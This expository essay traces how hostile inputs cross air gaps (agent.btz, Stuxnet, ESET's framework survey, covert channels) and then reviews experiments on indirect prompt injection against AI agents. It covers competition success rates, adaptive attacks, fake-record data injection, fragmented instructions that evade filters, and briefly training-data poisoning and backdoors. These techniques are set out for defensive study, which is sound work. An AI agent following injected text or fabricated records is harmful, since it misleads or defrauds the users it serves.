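In November 2008 the US Strategic Command suspended the use of all removable storage, from external hard drives to floppy disks, on both secret and unclassified networks. Many officers in the field objected. Fifteen months later the command began to allow some drives again, starting with units in Afghanistan, Iraq and other active operations. *Military eases thumb drive, flash media bans* (Garamone, 2010) reports that these units received kits with scanning and filtering equipment and could use only drives the government had bought. When a newspaper wrote that the Defense Department had lifted the ban, US Strategic Command replied in its *Federal Times clarification* (2010) that the ban was still in place and only "mission-essential" use was allowed.

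The ban also tested how much the work depended on drives. Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, the command's deputy commander, expected some units to stay without them because their people had learned other ways to move information. Other units evidently still needed them.

The military could also have stopped this worm without banning anything, by switching off autorun, the Windows feature that starts programs from a drive automatically. Troops could still have opened the files they needed.

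### The dispute over who was behind it

William Lynn, then the US deputy defense secretary, gave the official account in a 2010 magazine article, *Defending a New Domain*. He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which someone inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East.

Some of the people who had cleaned up the Agent.btz infection doubted that a foreign intelligence service was behind it. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) quotes an officer who said that Russian hackers had used the code before, but added, "But who knows?" Agent.btz was a variant of an older worm that the security company Symantec had put in its lowest risk category, and Shachtman asked why a spy service would launch such a weak attack. Lynn agreed that it was not the most capable threat but repeated that it was tied to a foreign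 intelligence service, though he would not describe the forensic evidence.

US officials suspected Russia almost immediately, and Russia called the allegation "groundless". Some former officials told Nakashima that the worm might have come from organised criminals looking for anything they could sell, while others had no doubt that its makers had aimed it at the Defense Department. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, later found that a spying tool called Red October searched flash drives for files that agent.btz had created, and concluded that Russian speakers had probably written both programs. Red October's makers evidently knew about the worm and wanted the data it had collected, but that does not establish who released the worm or whom its authors worked for.

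How the worm got in is also partly a guess. Investigators collected thousands of drives, many infected, but never identified the first one. In the scenario Nakashima presents as most likely, an American in Afghanistan, where most of the infections were, used a drive at an internet café and then put it into a classified machine. Lynn's article places the event in the Middle East. The difference matters to intent, because a worm already spreading on the internet could have reached a café computer without anyone targeting the military. In both versions, a member of staff carried the drive across the air gap.

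The air gap may have protected confidentiality even after it failed to protect integrity. Officials told Nakashima that they had found no evidence that agent.btz ever reached its controllers or delivered a document to them. Shachtman points out that the secret networks had very little connection to the internet, which would have made the worm hard to use even once it was inside. The clean-up still took nearly 14 months, and the head of Strategic Command said that he had asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month.

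### Stuxnet and the engineers' project files

The attackers behind Stuxnet wanted to break equipment at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, so keeping secrets in would not have protected the plant. It enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin a gas at high speed. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers operate the valves and motors in plants like this. Engineers write the controllers' programs in Siemens's Step 7 software on an ordinary Windows computer and save their work as a Step 7 project.

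The earliest known version of Stuxnet spread only through Step 7 projects. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a Symantec report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, dates it to November 2007 at the latest, when someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service. The malware infected projects on a computer's disk and on any removable drive plugged into it, then spread when people moved those projects by drive or email. It exploited a flaw in Step 7 but none in Windows.

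An engineer has to open a project to change a controller's program, and opening an infected project ran Stuxnet. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, note that engineers often do this work on computers with no connection to the internet or even to the plant's internal network. The air gap protects these computers from the internet, but it also means that someone has to carry in any part of the project that a colleague or contractor prepared elsewhere.

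Switching off autorun would not have stopped this version, because the hostile code was inside the document the engineer needed. A plant could avoid the risk by writing every project from scratch on the isolated computer, but then it couldn't use work done by anyone outside. Siemens could fix the flaw in Step 7 only after someone had discovered it.

Stuxnet 0.5 was built to act without instructions. Before acting on a controller, it checked whether the labels in the project matched those of one particular kind of plant. It then waited about 30 days for the enrichment process to run steadily. It recorded the normal readings and played them back while it closed valves on the centrifuges. McDonald and colleagues judge that this would have caused serious damage, but say it is unclear whether the attack succeeded. Later versions changed the centrifuges' speed instead and spread more aggressively,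 which the researchers take as a sign that the first version had not fully done what its creators wanted.

This design also limits what an owner can gain by blocking outgoing channels. Falliere and colleagues explain that the key computer was unlikely to have internet access, so the attackers put everything needed for the sabotage into the program itself. An owner has a second chance to stop a spy, who has to get the stolen files out, but this kind of sabotage doesn't require sending anything out.

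The evidence that Stuxnet was meant for Natanz is strong. The code checked for groups of centrifuges labelled A21 to A28, and public descriptions of the plant mention A24, A26 and A28. It was also written for cascades (linked sets) of up to 164 centrifuges arranged in 15 stages, which matches the plant's known layout.

The evidence about how Stuxnet got into the plant is much weaker. Falliere and colleagues describe a possible attack in which a contractor or an insider brought it in, knowingly or not, perhaps on a removable drive. They call this account "only speculation driven by the technical features".

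There is better evidence about where the later versions started, because each copy of Stuxnet kept a list of the computers it had passed through. From 3,280 copies, researchers traced about 12,000 infections back to ten original ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. At one organisation, someone had apparently plugged the same infected drive into three computers. The shortest time between a version's completion and its first infection was 12 hours. The lists do not show who carried an infected file into Natanz. They also come from versions released in 2009 and 2010, so they cannot show whether the 2007 version took the same route.

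### Seventeen kinds of malware, all using USB drives

Two famous cases might be unusual, so a larger collection is useful. ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, compared every known set of malware built to attack air-gapped networks. It found 17, which it calls frameworks because most consist of several programs that work together. ESET relied mainly on material published by more than ten organisations and did some analysis of its own to fill gaps. For three of the frameworks, it had only leaked documents and no copy of the malware.

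Air-gap malware had no accepted definition, so ESET's researchers had to debate what counted. They settled on malware that lets an isolated computer and the attacker communicate through a hidden offline channel, either both ways or only outwards from the computer.

All 17 frameworks used USB drives to carry data across the gap. At least 13 of them used malicious shortcut files or autorun files on those drives to infect the first isolated computer or to spread from it to others. A shortcut is a small file that points to another file or program. Windows has had more than ten critical flaws in how it handles shortcuts in ten years, and Microsoft has fixed them all. ESET found no actual or suspected case of a framework sending data across the gap by sound, radio or any other covert physical means.

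Some frameworks exploited a flaw to start running on the isolated computer without anyone opening a file. Others relied on an unsuspecting user opening a document or installer that the attacker had tampered with. In some attacks, someone inside the building ran the program on purpose. Owners can prevent most automatic starts by restricting what Windows does with a drive. Tampered documents are harder to exclude because they look like the files that people use the drive to bring in.

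About half of the frameworks could only send data out. They carried a list of tasks, such as copying certain kinds of file, that the attacker could not change later. The rest could also receive commands. In most frameworks, a second infected computer, which had internet access, passed data between the drive and the attacker. An employee who used the same drive in both computers would unknowingly complete the connection.

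ESET also reports that every framework was built for espionage, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged machinery but also collected information about Step 7 projects. This finding partly reflects ESET's definition of air-gap malware, which excludes a program that enters on a drive, damages a machine and never communicates with anyone, although that would be a clear case of harm through required input. The finding about USB drives does not have this weakness, because a framework that used radio or sound would have met the definition.

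When it announced the study, ESET advised owners to remove or disable USB ports wherever they can, block programs from running directly off a drive, and clean each drive before connecting it to an isolated computer. It acknowledged that some organisations cannot remove every port. Cleaning drives in a separate place is the idea behind import gateways.

### GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper

Attackers have kept using drives since that study. In 2024 ESET described two toolsets used by GoldenJackal, a group that spies on governments and diplomats. The group used the first against a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and the second against a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET considered it unusual for one group to build two such toolsets in five years.

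At the embassy, the malware used an ordinary drive to carry data between an isolated computer and a connected one. It stored a description of the isolated computer on the drive, then sent it to the attackers' server when someone plugged the drive into the connected computer. The server sent back programs, which reached the isolated computer the next time someone used the drive there. The user probably had to be tricked only once, into opening something that looked like a folder. After that, the user only had to keep moving the drive between the two computers as usual.

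ESET never found the component that first put the malware on the drive or the one that copied files from the isolated computer, but inferred from the rest of the toolset that both must exist. It also could not determine how GoldenJackal had infected the connected computers, though Kaspersky had reported that the group used tampered software and malicious documents elsewhere. ESET did not attribute the group to any country, and gave little weight to a term in the code that might indicate Russian-speaking developers.

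The Ruby Jumper campaign came to light in December 2025. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026), a report for the security company Zscaler, attributes it with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. An attack began when someone opened a malicious shortcut, which displayed an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article about the Palestinian–Israeli conflict. The malware that followed could record keystrokes, sound and video.

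One of its tools used removable drives to carry commands in and stolen data out, much as GoldenJackal's did. Another hid the victim's own files on a drive and put shortcuts with the same names in their place. A colleague who plugged the drive into another computer and clicked on what looked like a familiar report would infect that computer. Advice not to open unfamiliar files would not help, because the shortcut appears to be the file the colleague wanted.

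Park does not name an isolated network that the campaign breached. The file meant to infect new computers was empty when the malware first installed it, and he thinks the attackers filled it in later. His report is therefore good evidence that APT37 prepared to breach isolated networks, but weaker evidence that it succeeded. Still, attackers don't usually build tools for a route they expect to fail, and APT37 chose the route agent.btz took in 2008.

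### Leaking data through the air

Laboratory researchers have developed many ways to send data across an air gap without a removable drive. A computer gives off sound, heat, light and radio waves. Malware that controls the hardware can vary these to send data to a nearby receiver, just as Lampson's confined service could signal by varying the load on a shared machine.

In 2013 Michael Hanspach and Michael Goetz sent data between laptops in sound too high for most adults to hear, at about 20 bits per second over 19.7 metres. In 2014 Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel built AirHopper, which produced radio signals from a computer's screen cable. A mobile phone seven metres away could pick up as many as 480 bits per second. Guri's RAMBO experiment in 2024 used radio signals from the computer's memory to send 1,000 bits per second to a radio receiver with a simple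 antenna a few metres away.

| Experiment | Carrier | Bits per second | Time to send a 4,096-bit encryption key | Time to send a one-megabyte document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, 2013 | Laptop loudspeaker | 20 | 3 minutes 25 seconds | 4.6 days |
| AirHopper, 2014 | Screen cable | 480 | 8.5 seconds | 4.6 hours |
| RAMBO, 2024 | Memory | 1,000 | 4.1 seconds | 2.2 hours |

At these rates, an attacker could easily steal a key or a password, and a single document with some patience. Stealing thousands of documents would take months or years.

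All three experiments assume that the attacker has already put malware on the isolated computer and has a receiver within range. They measure how quickly a secret could leave, but don't address how the malware got in. Some channels can also carry commands inwards. Guri and colleagues, for example, have made two adjacent computers signal to each other by heating up and sensing each other's heat. But the isolated computer responds only if malware on it is already monitoring its temperature sensors.

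Some people claim that real attacks have used covert channels to cross air gaps. In 2013 the security researcher Dragos Ruiu reported malware that communicated between isolated laptops by ultrasound. ESET mentions alleged sightings of this kind, but says nobody has publicly analysed and disclosed a peer-reviewed case. A leaked catalogue of NSA equipment listed a radio transmitter hidden in a USB plug, so at least one agency thought radio was worth pursuing. Someone would have had to fit the plug to the target's equipment, and the catalogue entry does not show where anyone used it.

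ESET advises owners of air-gapped systems to block the methods that known malware uses before worrying about those demonstrated in laboratories. This is sensible for most owners, because an attacker who got in on a drive can usually send data out on the same drive. The laboratory methods matter more to an owner who lets drives in but never out, because an attacker with malware inside would then have a reason to try a harder way of getting data out.

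### Software that must process whatever arrives

Computers without an air gap can have the same problem within a single program, if that program has to accept data from anyone. Two attacks that became public in 2021 exploited programs of this kind whose jobs seemed harmless.

A mobile phone has to receive messages from strangers, and it starts processing them before its owner has looked at them. In 2020 Apple introduced BlastDoor, a sandbox for incoming messages on iPhones. The following year Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found an attack on a Saudi activist's phone that did not require the activist to tap on anything. Citizen Lab called the attack FORCEDENTRY and attributed it to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments.

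Ian Beer and Samuel Groß of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, analysed the incoming file, a PDF named as if it were an animated picture. The phone handled files with such names partly outside BlastDoor, in a program that contained a faulty decoder for compressed images. The file used more than 70,000 of the decoder's ordinary operations to build a small working computer, an extreme example of a weird machine. Beer and Groß reported that Apple fixed the flaw and later moved all processing of animated pictures into BlastDoor.

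FORCEDENTRY got past the sandbox because some untrusted data was processed outside it. To know what a sandbox protects, an owner has to find every program that touches the data, including ones that seem only to prepare it for display. The invoice company might sandbox its agent carefully but forget the program that makes preview images of the PDFs for the clerk.

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. A useful log has to include what outsiders send, such as failed logins and odd requests, because investigators will want to see it. But until December 2021, Log4j treated certain text in a message as a request to look something up, which let outsiders make a server fetch and run hostile code. The text could pass through several other systems before Log4j recorded it, so a server that no outsider could contact directly might still be at risk.

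The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board expected in 2022 that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for a decade or longer. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. Blocking outgoing connections would often have helped by preventing servers from fetching code from the attacker's machine.

Both repairs were possible because neither program needed the ability that the attacker used. A picture decoder doesn't need to perform arbitrary computations, and a logging component can record text without acting on it. The invoice agent's developers can't make a similar repair, because the company installed the agent to respond to the meaning of what it reads.

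### The cases that never become reports

We know about these cases only because somebody discovered them, and discovery can take years. SecurityWeek notes that one framework in ESET's collection dates from 2005, although it was first described publicly in 2014. A copy of Stuxnet 0.5 had been in a public scanning service since 2007, but Symantec recognised it only after studying the later versions, which it first reported on in 2010. There may be attacks from recent years that nobody will describe until the 2030s.

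Security companies find much of their malware through telemetry, the reports that their products send back from customers' computers. ESET points out that products on an isolated network send no such reports, which leaves a large blind spot. The companies therefore see mostly the malware on connected computers. For example, ESET saw the GoldenJackal program that ran on a connected computer and collected files from drives, but not the component that must have copied those files from the isolated computer.

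Symantec's figures for Stuxnet had the same gap. By September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran, by monitoring traffic to the servers that Stuxnet contacted. This method missed computers that could not reach those servers, which usually included the engineering computers Stuxnet targeted. Reports of new infections in Iran had stopped in August. Falliere and colleagues thought this was probably because Iran had blocked the connections, not because the worm had stopped spreading there.

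Some methods are also easier to discover than others. NSA analysts found agent.btz because it kept trying to contact its maker, and a worm that stayed silent might have lasted much longer. Malware on a drive sooner or later passes through a connected computer, where a security product may detect it, but a radio signal from a memory chip leaves no file on any connected computer. ESET's finding that nobody has used such signals therefore partly reflects what ESET and others were able to see. That does not mean secret radio attacks are common, since drives are cheap and have worked for nearly twenty years, so most attackers have had little reason to try anything else.

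Successful isolation rarely produces a report. If an air gap stops an attack, the attacker may give up, and the owner may never learn that anyone tried. An organisation that does notice a failed attempt on a secret network has good reasons not to publish it. The collected cases are therefore almost all failures of air gaps, which makes isolation look less effective than it is.

Because of these omissions, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 17 frameworks. If researchers discover half of all such malware, the true number is about 34, and if they discover a tenth, it is about 170. Calculating the rate would also require the number of isolated networks that have been attacked, which nobody knows. The known attackers were mostly well-funded groups targeting governments, and they are unlikely to be interested in an invoice company. The company faces ordinary thieves, who have less money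 but don't need to cross an air gap because the company accepts files from its suppliers.

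## Experiments on AI agents that read hostile text

In an experiment, researchers can count failed attacks as well as successful ones, so they can calculate a failure rate, which case reports cannot provide. For AI agents, this work goes back to *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), in which Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection.

### What the experimenters measure

The experimenter gives an agent a legitimate task, such as summarising the day's emails, and puts a hostile passage into one of the items it has to read. The experimenter decides beforehand what counts as harm, which for an agent that handles invoices could be a proposal to pay into the attacker's bank account. After each run, a program or a second language model checks whether the harm occurred. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which it did.

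The measured rate of successful attacks depends partly on who or what checks the runs. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering models from several developers, attacks compromised 19.6% of runs according to a language model and 15.4% according to a set of fixed rules.

Experimenters usually measure how many legitimate tasks an agent completes as well as how often it resists attacks, because an agent that refused to open any invoice would never fall for a hostile one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *PIPETTE* why the need to complete the task makes hostile text harder to handle than a jailbreak, in which the user asks for something harmful and the model can refuse. An agent that finds a hostile passage in a document has to ignore it and still use the rest.

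### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week public competition with a $40,000 prize fund and published the results in March 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2% of the time.

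In 18 of the competition's 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for work such as shopping, healthcare or finance. In another 15 it wrote or reviewed code, and in the remaining eight it operated a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The published rates leave out four scenarios from a trial round.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hostile marketing email causes the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks ordinary, so the user may miss the deadline.

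In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it, which lowers the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those counted as successful. Attacks that leave no sign in the reply would be the more dangerous ones for the invoice company, because the clerk sees the agent's proposal but not the steps that led to it.

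Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a rate of 8.5%, and participants found at least one that worked in all 37 scenarios. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and participants succeeded against it in 13 scenarios. General ability explains little of this difference. Kimi K2 scores about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult science exam, but attacks on it succeeded 4.8% of the time. Across the 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between exam scores and success rates, which could be due to chance. They think a developer's training methods matter more.

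Attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools (4.82%), followed by computer-use agents (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). The invoice agent most resembles the agents with tools, although those agents could usually do more than propose a payment.

### Attacks that work on several models

After the competition, the researchers collected 2,679 successful attacks and tried each one on all 13 models in the competition and two others. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models in the competition. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

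Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a weakness many models share, while simpler attacks are enough against weaker models. A thief who cannot experiment on the company's agent could practise on a similar one, but would probably learn little from a much weaker one.

One attack template, in 63 nearly identical versions, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A filter could catch close copies of it. But a filter built mainly from attacks on weak models might miss those that work on strong models, which are scarcer because strong models seldom fail.

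Unlike most suppliers of text, the participants saw the whole conversation before the agent read what they wrote, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, and warn against reading them as the frequency of attacks in real use.

A better attacker could succeed more often than these results show, however. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find attacks and tested it against GPT-5.1 in a replica of the competition, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not been trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. A low success rate for human attackers may therefore partly reflect the limits of their patience and skill.

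### What repetition does to a low rate

If every attempt had the same chance p of success, whatever had happened before, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success passes one half at the 139th attempt, since 0.995¹³⁹ is about 0.498. The table gives the same calculation for five of the competition's models.

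| Model | Success rate per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 139 | 460 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 69 | 230 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 53 | 176 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 15 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 8 | 26 |

On these figures, a thief who sent three hostile invoices every working day would be more likely than not to have succeeded at least once after about nine weeks against the strongest model, and by the third day against the weakest. Several thieves acting separately would together reach those odds sooner.

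Real attempts are not independent, though, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Participants never succeeded against Opus in 24 of the 37 scenarios. Suppose the true success rate per attempt was zero in those scenarios and about 1.4% in the other 13, for an average of 0.5%. An attacker who picked one scenario at random and made 460 attempts on it would then have about a 35% chance of success, not the 90% expected if attempts were independent. More attempts on the same scenario would hardly help, because an attacker who had still not succeeded would probably have picked one where attacks never work.

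An attacker who has succeeded once can reuse the attack with odds far better than 0.5%. When the researchers repeated attacks that had already worked on a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. A thief could also share the attack with others, which makes the first success much more valuable than the average rate suggests. However, a clerk who spots one bad proposal may block the supplier, a risk that participants in the competition did not face.

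The formula that treats repeated attacks as independent can overestimate their chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The formula predicts about 38% and 99%, which is close for ten attempts but much too high for 100, probably because nothing the attackers tried worked on some of the tasks.

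The same model's failure rate is 0.5% over all competition attempts, 2.5% against the collected attacks that had already worked on at least one model, and 4.7% against very strong attacks. The company cannot treat any one of these as the model's true failure rate, because each depends on who is attacking.

The success rate of attacks also depends on the environment in which the agent works. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

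### Rates for newer models

Developers now often include rates for prompt injection in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The table compares some of the models released in 2026. The first two rows come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on an Anthropic card, and the third comes from a web agency's reading of the Claude Fable 5 card (Digital Applied, 2026). In the last row, the earlier figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and the later one is calculated from the 97.13% resistance reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

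| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer, one attempt | Claude Opus 4.6: 17.8% | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.43% |
| Using a web browser, no extra safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6: 80.41% | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.68% |
| Writing code, adaptive attacks | Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Claude Fable 5: 0.41% |
| OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Sol: 2.87% |

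The rate fell in every row, and in the first row it fell to about a fortieth of its previous value. Some of the new rates are based on very few successes. The 0.68% for web browsing is one success in 148, so one more would have doubled it.

Comparing rows is risky. Opus 4.6 scored 0% in one coding test and the later Opus 4.8 scored 2.09% in another, but the second test may just have been harder. Even the two OpenAI figures are comparable only if the company used the same test in August and October.

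Cross also reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the hostile text arrives as a message to the model. Its failure rate was therefore nearly 300 times higher when the text came through data. This fits He and colleagues' point that an agent can't simply refuse a document it needs for its task.

Rates for these models do not carry over to the newest ones, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Developers report an encouraging trend. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the forerunner of GPT-6.2 Astra, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. But *INFUSE* found that newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 failed in 26.3% of runs, while GPT-5-Nano, a much smaller model of the same generation,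 failed in 8.4%.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Gemini 4 Argon as both a target and an attacker, and concluded that more capable models make better attackers. Argon was better than weaker models at wording injections so that the target would not become suspicious. Models that were better at finding and exploiting software flaws also tended to be more successful attackers. When a company upgrades its agent, attackers will probably upgrade their models too, so testing the new agent against last year's attackers may make it look safer than it is.

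Gray Swan's organisers planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios, because fixed tests quickly go out of date. Developers have since used its material before releasing models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the competition's test set and a later public challenge with a bug bounty among the outside evaluations of the model.

### Defences that meet an attacker who has studied them

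A developer has to settle on a defence before releasing it, and the attacker can then study it. Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested published defences with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study named after this advantage. According to Dziemian and colleagues, the attacks easily got past defences whose designers had reported an attack success rate of 0%. Human testers got past them too.

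The designers' figures may have been correct. A defence can stop every attack written before it existed and still be easy to beat with one written afterwards.

He and colleagues point out that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. It can describe an attacker who knows how the defence works, or one who tries an attack, watches what the agent does and revises the next attempt. The strongest automated attacks are adaptive in the second sense. One language model rewrites the hostile passage while another scores how close the agent came to the harmful action, and the process can take hundreds of runs for each task. An attacker outside the company that runs the agent may not be able to watch it so closely. But if the company buys a widely sold filter, the attacker can buy it too and test attacks on it privately.

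Meta's SecAlign-70B is a published defence, a model trained specifically to prefer the user's instructions to instructions in data. In the competition, it still belonged to a group of open models that Dziemian and colleagues found generally less robust than the leading commercial ones. The underlying model might have done worse without this training, so the result doesn't show that the training was useless.

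### More attacks and a weaker agent

Developers often collect attacks that work on an agent and train the agent to resist them. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported a case in which a larger collection of attacks did not produce a safer agent.

Researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the two collections of working attacks contained 7,132 and 4,282 examples. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three unfamiliar kinds of attack. Under the most effective of the three, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), and the other copy failed on 11 (27.5%).

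The experiment compares two trained agents, so it does not show that training made either of them more vulnerable than an untrained one. The researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the attack success rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. The gap of eight tasks in 40 could be partly luck, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried.

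He and colleagues blame repetition, at least in part. When a tool is rewarded for every success, training does little to push it toward a second technique once the first one works. Both tools had a feature meant to encourage variety, but it measured variety in wording. According to Zorz, RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool had satisfied the measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

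The researchers' alternative, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward when it succeeds with a new technique. Ready-made attacks then worked on the trained agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 61.86% before training, so the gain in safety did not come from completing fewer tasks.

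The same reasoning applies to a filter that learns from examples. A vendor may advertise that it trained its filter on a million attacks, but the invoice company would learn more from the number of different techniques among them. The company should also ask what the filter does with the rest of a document when it finds an attack. If it discards the whole invoice, a hostile passage can still stop a genuine supplier from being paid.

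### False data without any instruction

Many defences try to stop a model from treating data as instructions. David C argues that language models have no boundary between the two, which suggests that this will always be difficult. Even complete success would leave another weakness. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) showed that an attacker can pass off false data as trusted data without using any instructions.

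An email reaches an agent as a record with several parts, including the sender's address, which the mail service fills in, and the body, which the email's writer controls. The agent can normally rely on the address but not on the body. In one of the attacks, text in the body of an email led the agent to perceive a second email, from someone the user trusted, that nobody had sent. The agent kept working on the user's task but was wrong about who had written what.

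A conventional program recognises the boundary between two parts of a record only by exact symbols, but a language model interprets the structure approximately, so text that merely resembles a boundary can mislead it. Across six models, attacks that exploited this succeeded 31.3–43.3% of the time with records in JSON, a common data format, and 33.3–100% of the time with the structure of web pages.

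Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in products already in use. Web agents, including Claude in Chrome, clicked on things the attacker had chosen. Coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, ran hostile commands because they mistook a stranger's comment for a project maintainer's. In another case, a false record of an earlier step led an agent to accept a code change without reviewing it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

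Existing defences missed most data attacks. Some of the best defences held the success rate of instruction attacks to between 0.0% and 0.7%, but data attacks against such defences succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. A filter that searches for commands cannot detect a data attack, because the attack contains no commands. The filter could search for text that imitates a record, but genuine invoices also contain many names, dates, account numbers and tables.

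If the invoice company's agent received the supplier's text and the company's own register as one long passage, it might mistake words in the PDF for an entry in the register. Having conventional software look up the bank account in the register would also help here, and designs such as CaMeL go further by tracking where each piece of data came from.

### Instructions in harmless pieces

A filter that looks for commands can miss one that arrives in parts. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in September. They split an attacker's aim between two fragments, neither of which contained all of it, and placed them far apart in a long, otherwise harmless text. Another passage prompted the agent to connect the fragments without identifying their subject.

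An automated search then revised the fragments and the connecting passage based on how the agent had behaved. A judging model scored each failed attempt from 1 to 9 so that the search could distinguish near misses from attempts the agent had ignored. The researchers tried the method on seven models working with email, the code-sharing site GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack. It had an average success rate of 61.4%, compared with 32.8% for a similar search that kept the hostile instruction in one piece, and it did better on all seven models.

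These rates are high partly because the attacker could run the target agent repeatedly during the search and see every action it took. Lee and colleagues also found that the strongest attacks needed both the fragments and the search, so an attacker who only cut an instruction in half should expect lower success rates.

This attack relies on an ability that agents need, because people use them to collect facts from several places, combine them and act on them. An agent that could not connect two distant passages would resist the attack, but it would also miss a delivery note that changes the meaning of an invoice.

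A filter that checks each document separately can approve every fragment, because each is harmless alone. The fragments also worked when they arrived through separate tools. To catch them, a filter would need to see everything the agent has read and be about as good as the agent at putting it together. Ball and colleagues' argument against filters much weaker than the model they protect applies here even though the attack uses no cryptography. A filter that capable would probably be a language model itself, and the attacker could then write text aimed at both the filter and the agent.

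The invoice agent starts fresh with each invoice, which offers some protection. If a thief puts one fragment in Monday's invoice and the other in Tuesday's, the agent will not normally see both together. But a single long PDF can hold both fragments, with plenty of harmless text between them.

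## Experiments on training data as an input

The company can decide what its agent reads, but it had no control over the text used to train the agent's language model. In pretraining, developers have the model predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. They then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of chosen examples. Training data is therefore an input the model must read before anyone can sandbox the model's use.

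A hostile invoice can affect the agent only while the invoice is in its context, and starting a new session removes it. Training text changes the model's weights, so its effect carries over to every session. Planting harmful text in training data is called data poisoning. The attacker doesn't need to send the agent anything later unless the attack is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the model reads a particular piece of text, called the trigger. A test that doesn't include the trigger will probably miss the backdoor.

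### The 250-document result

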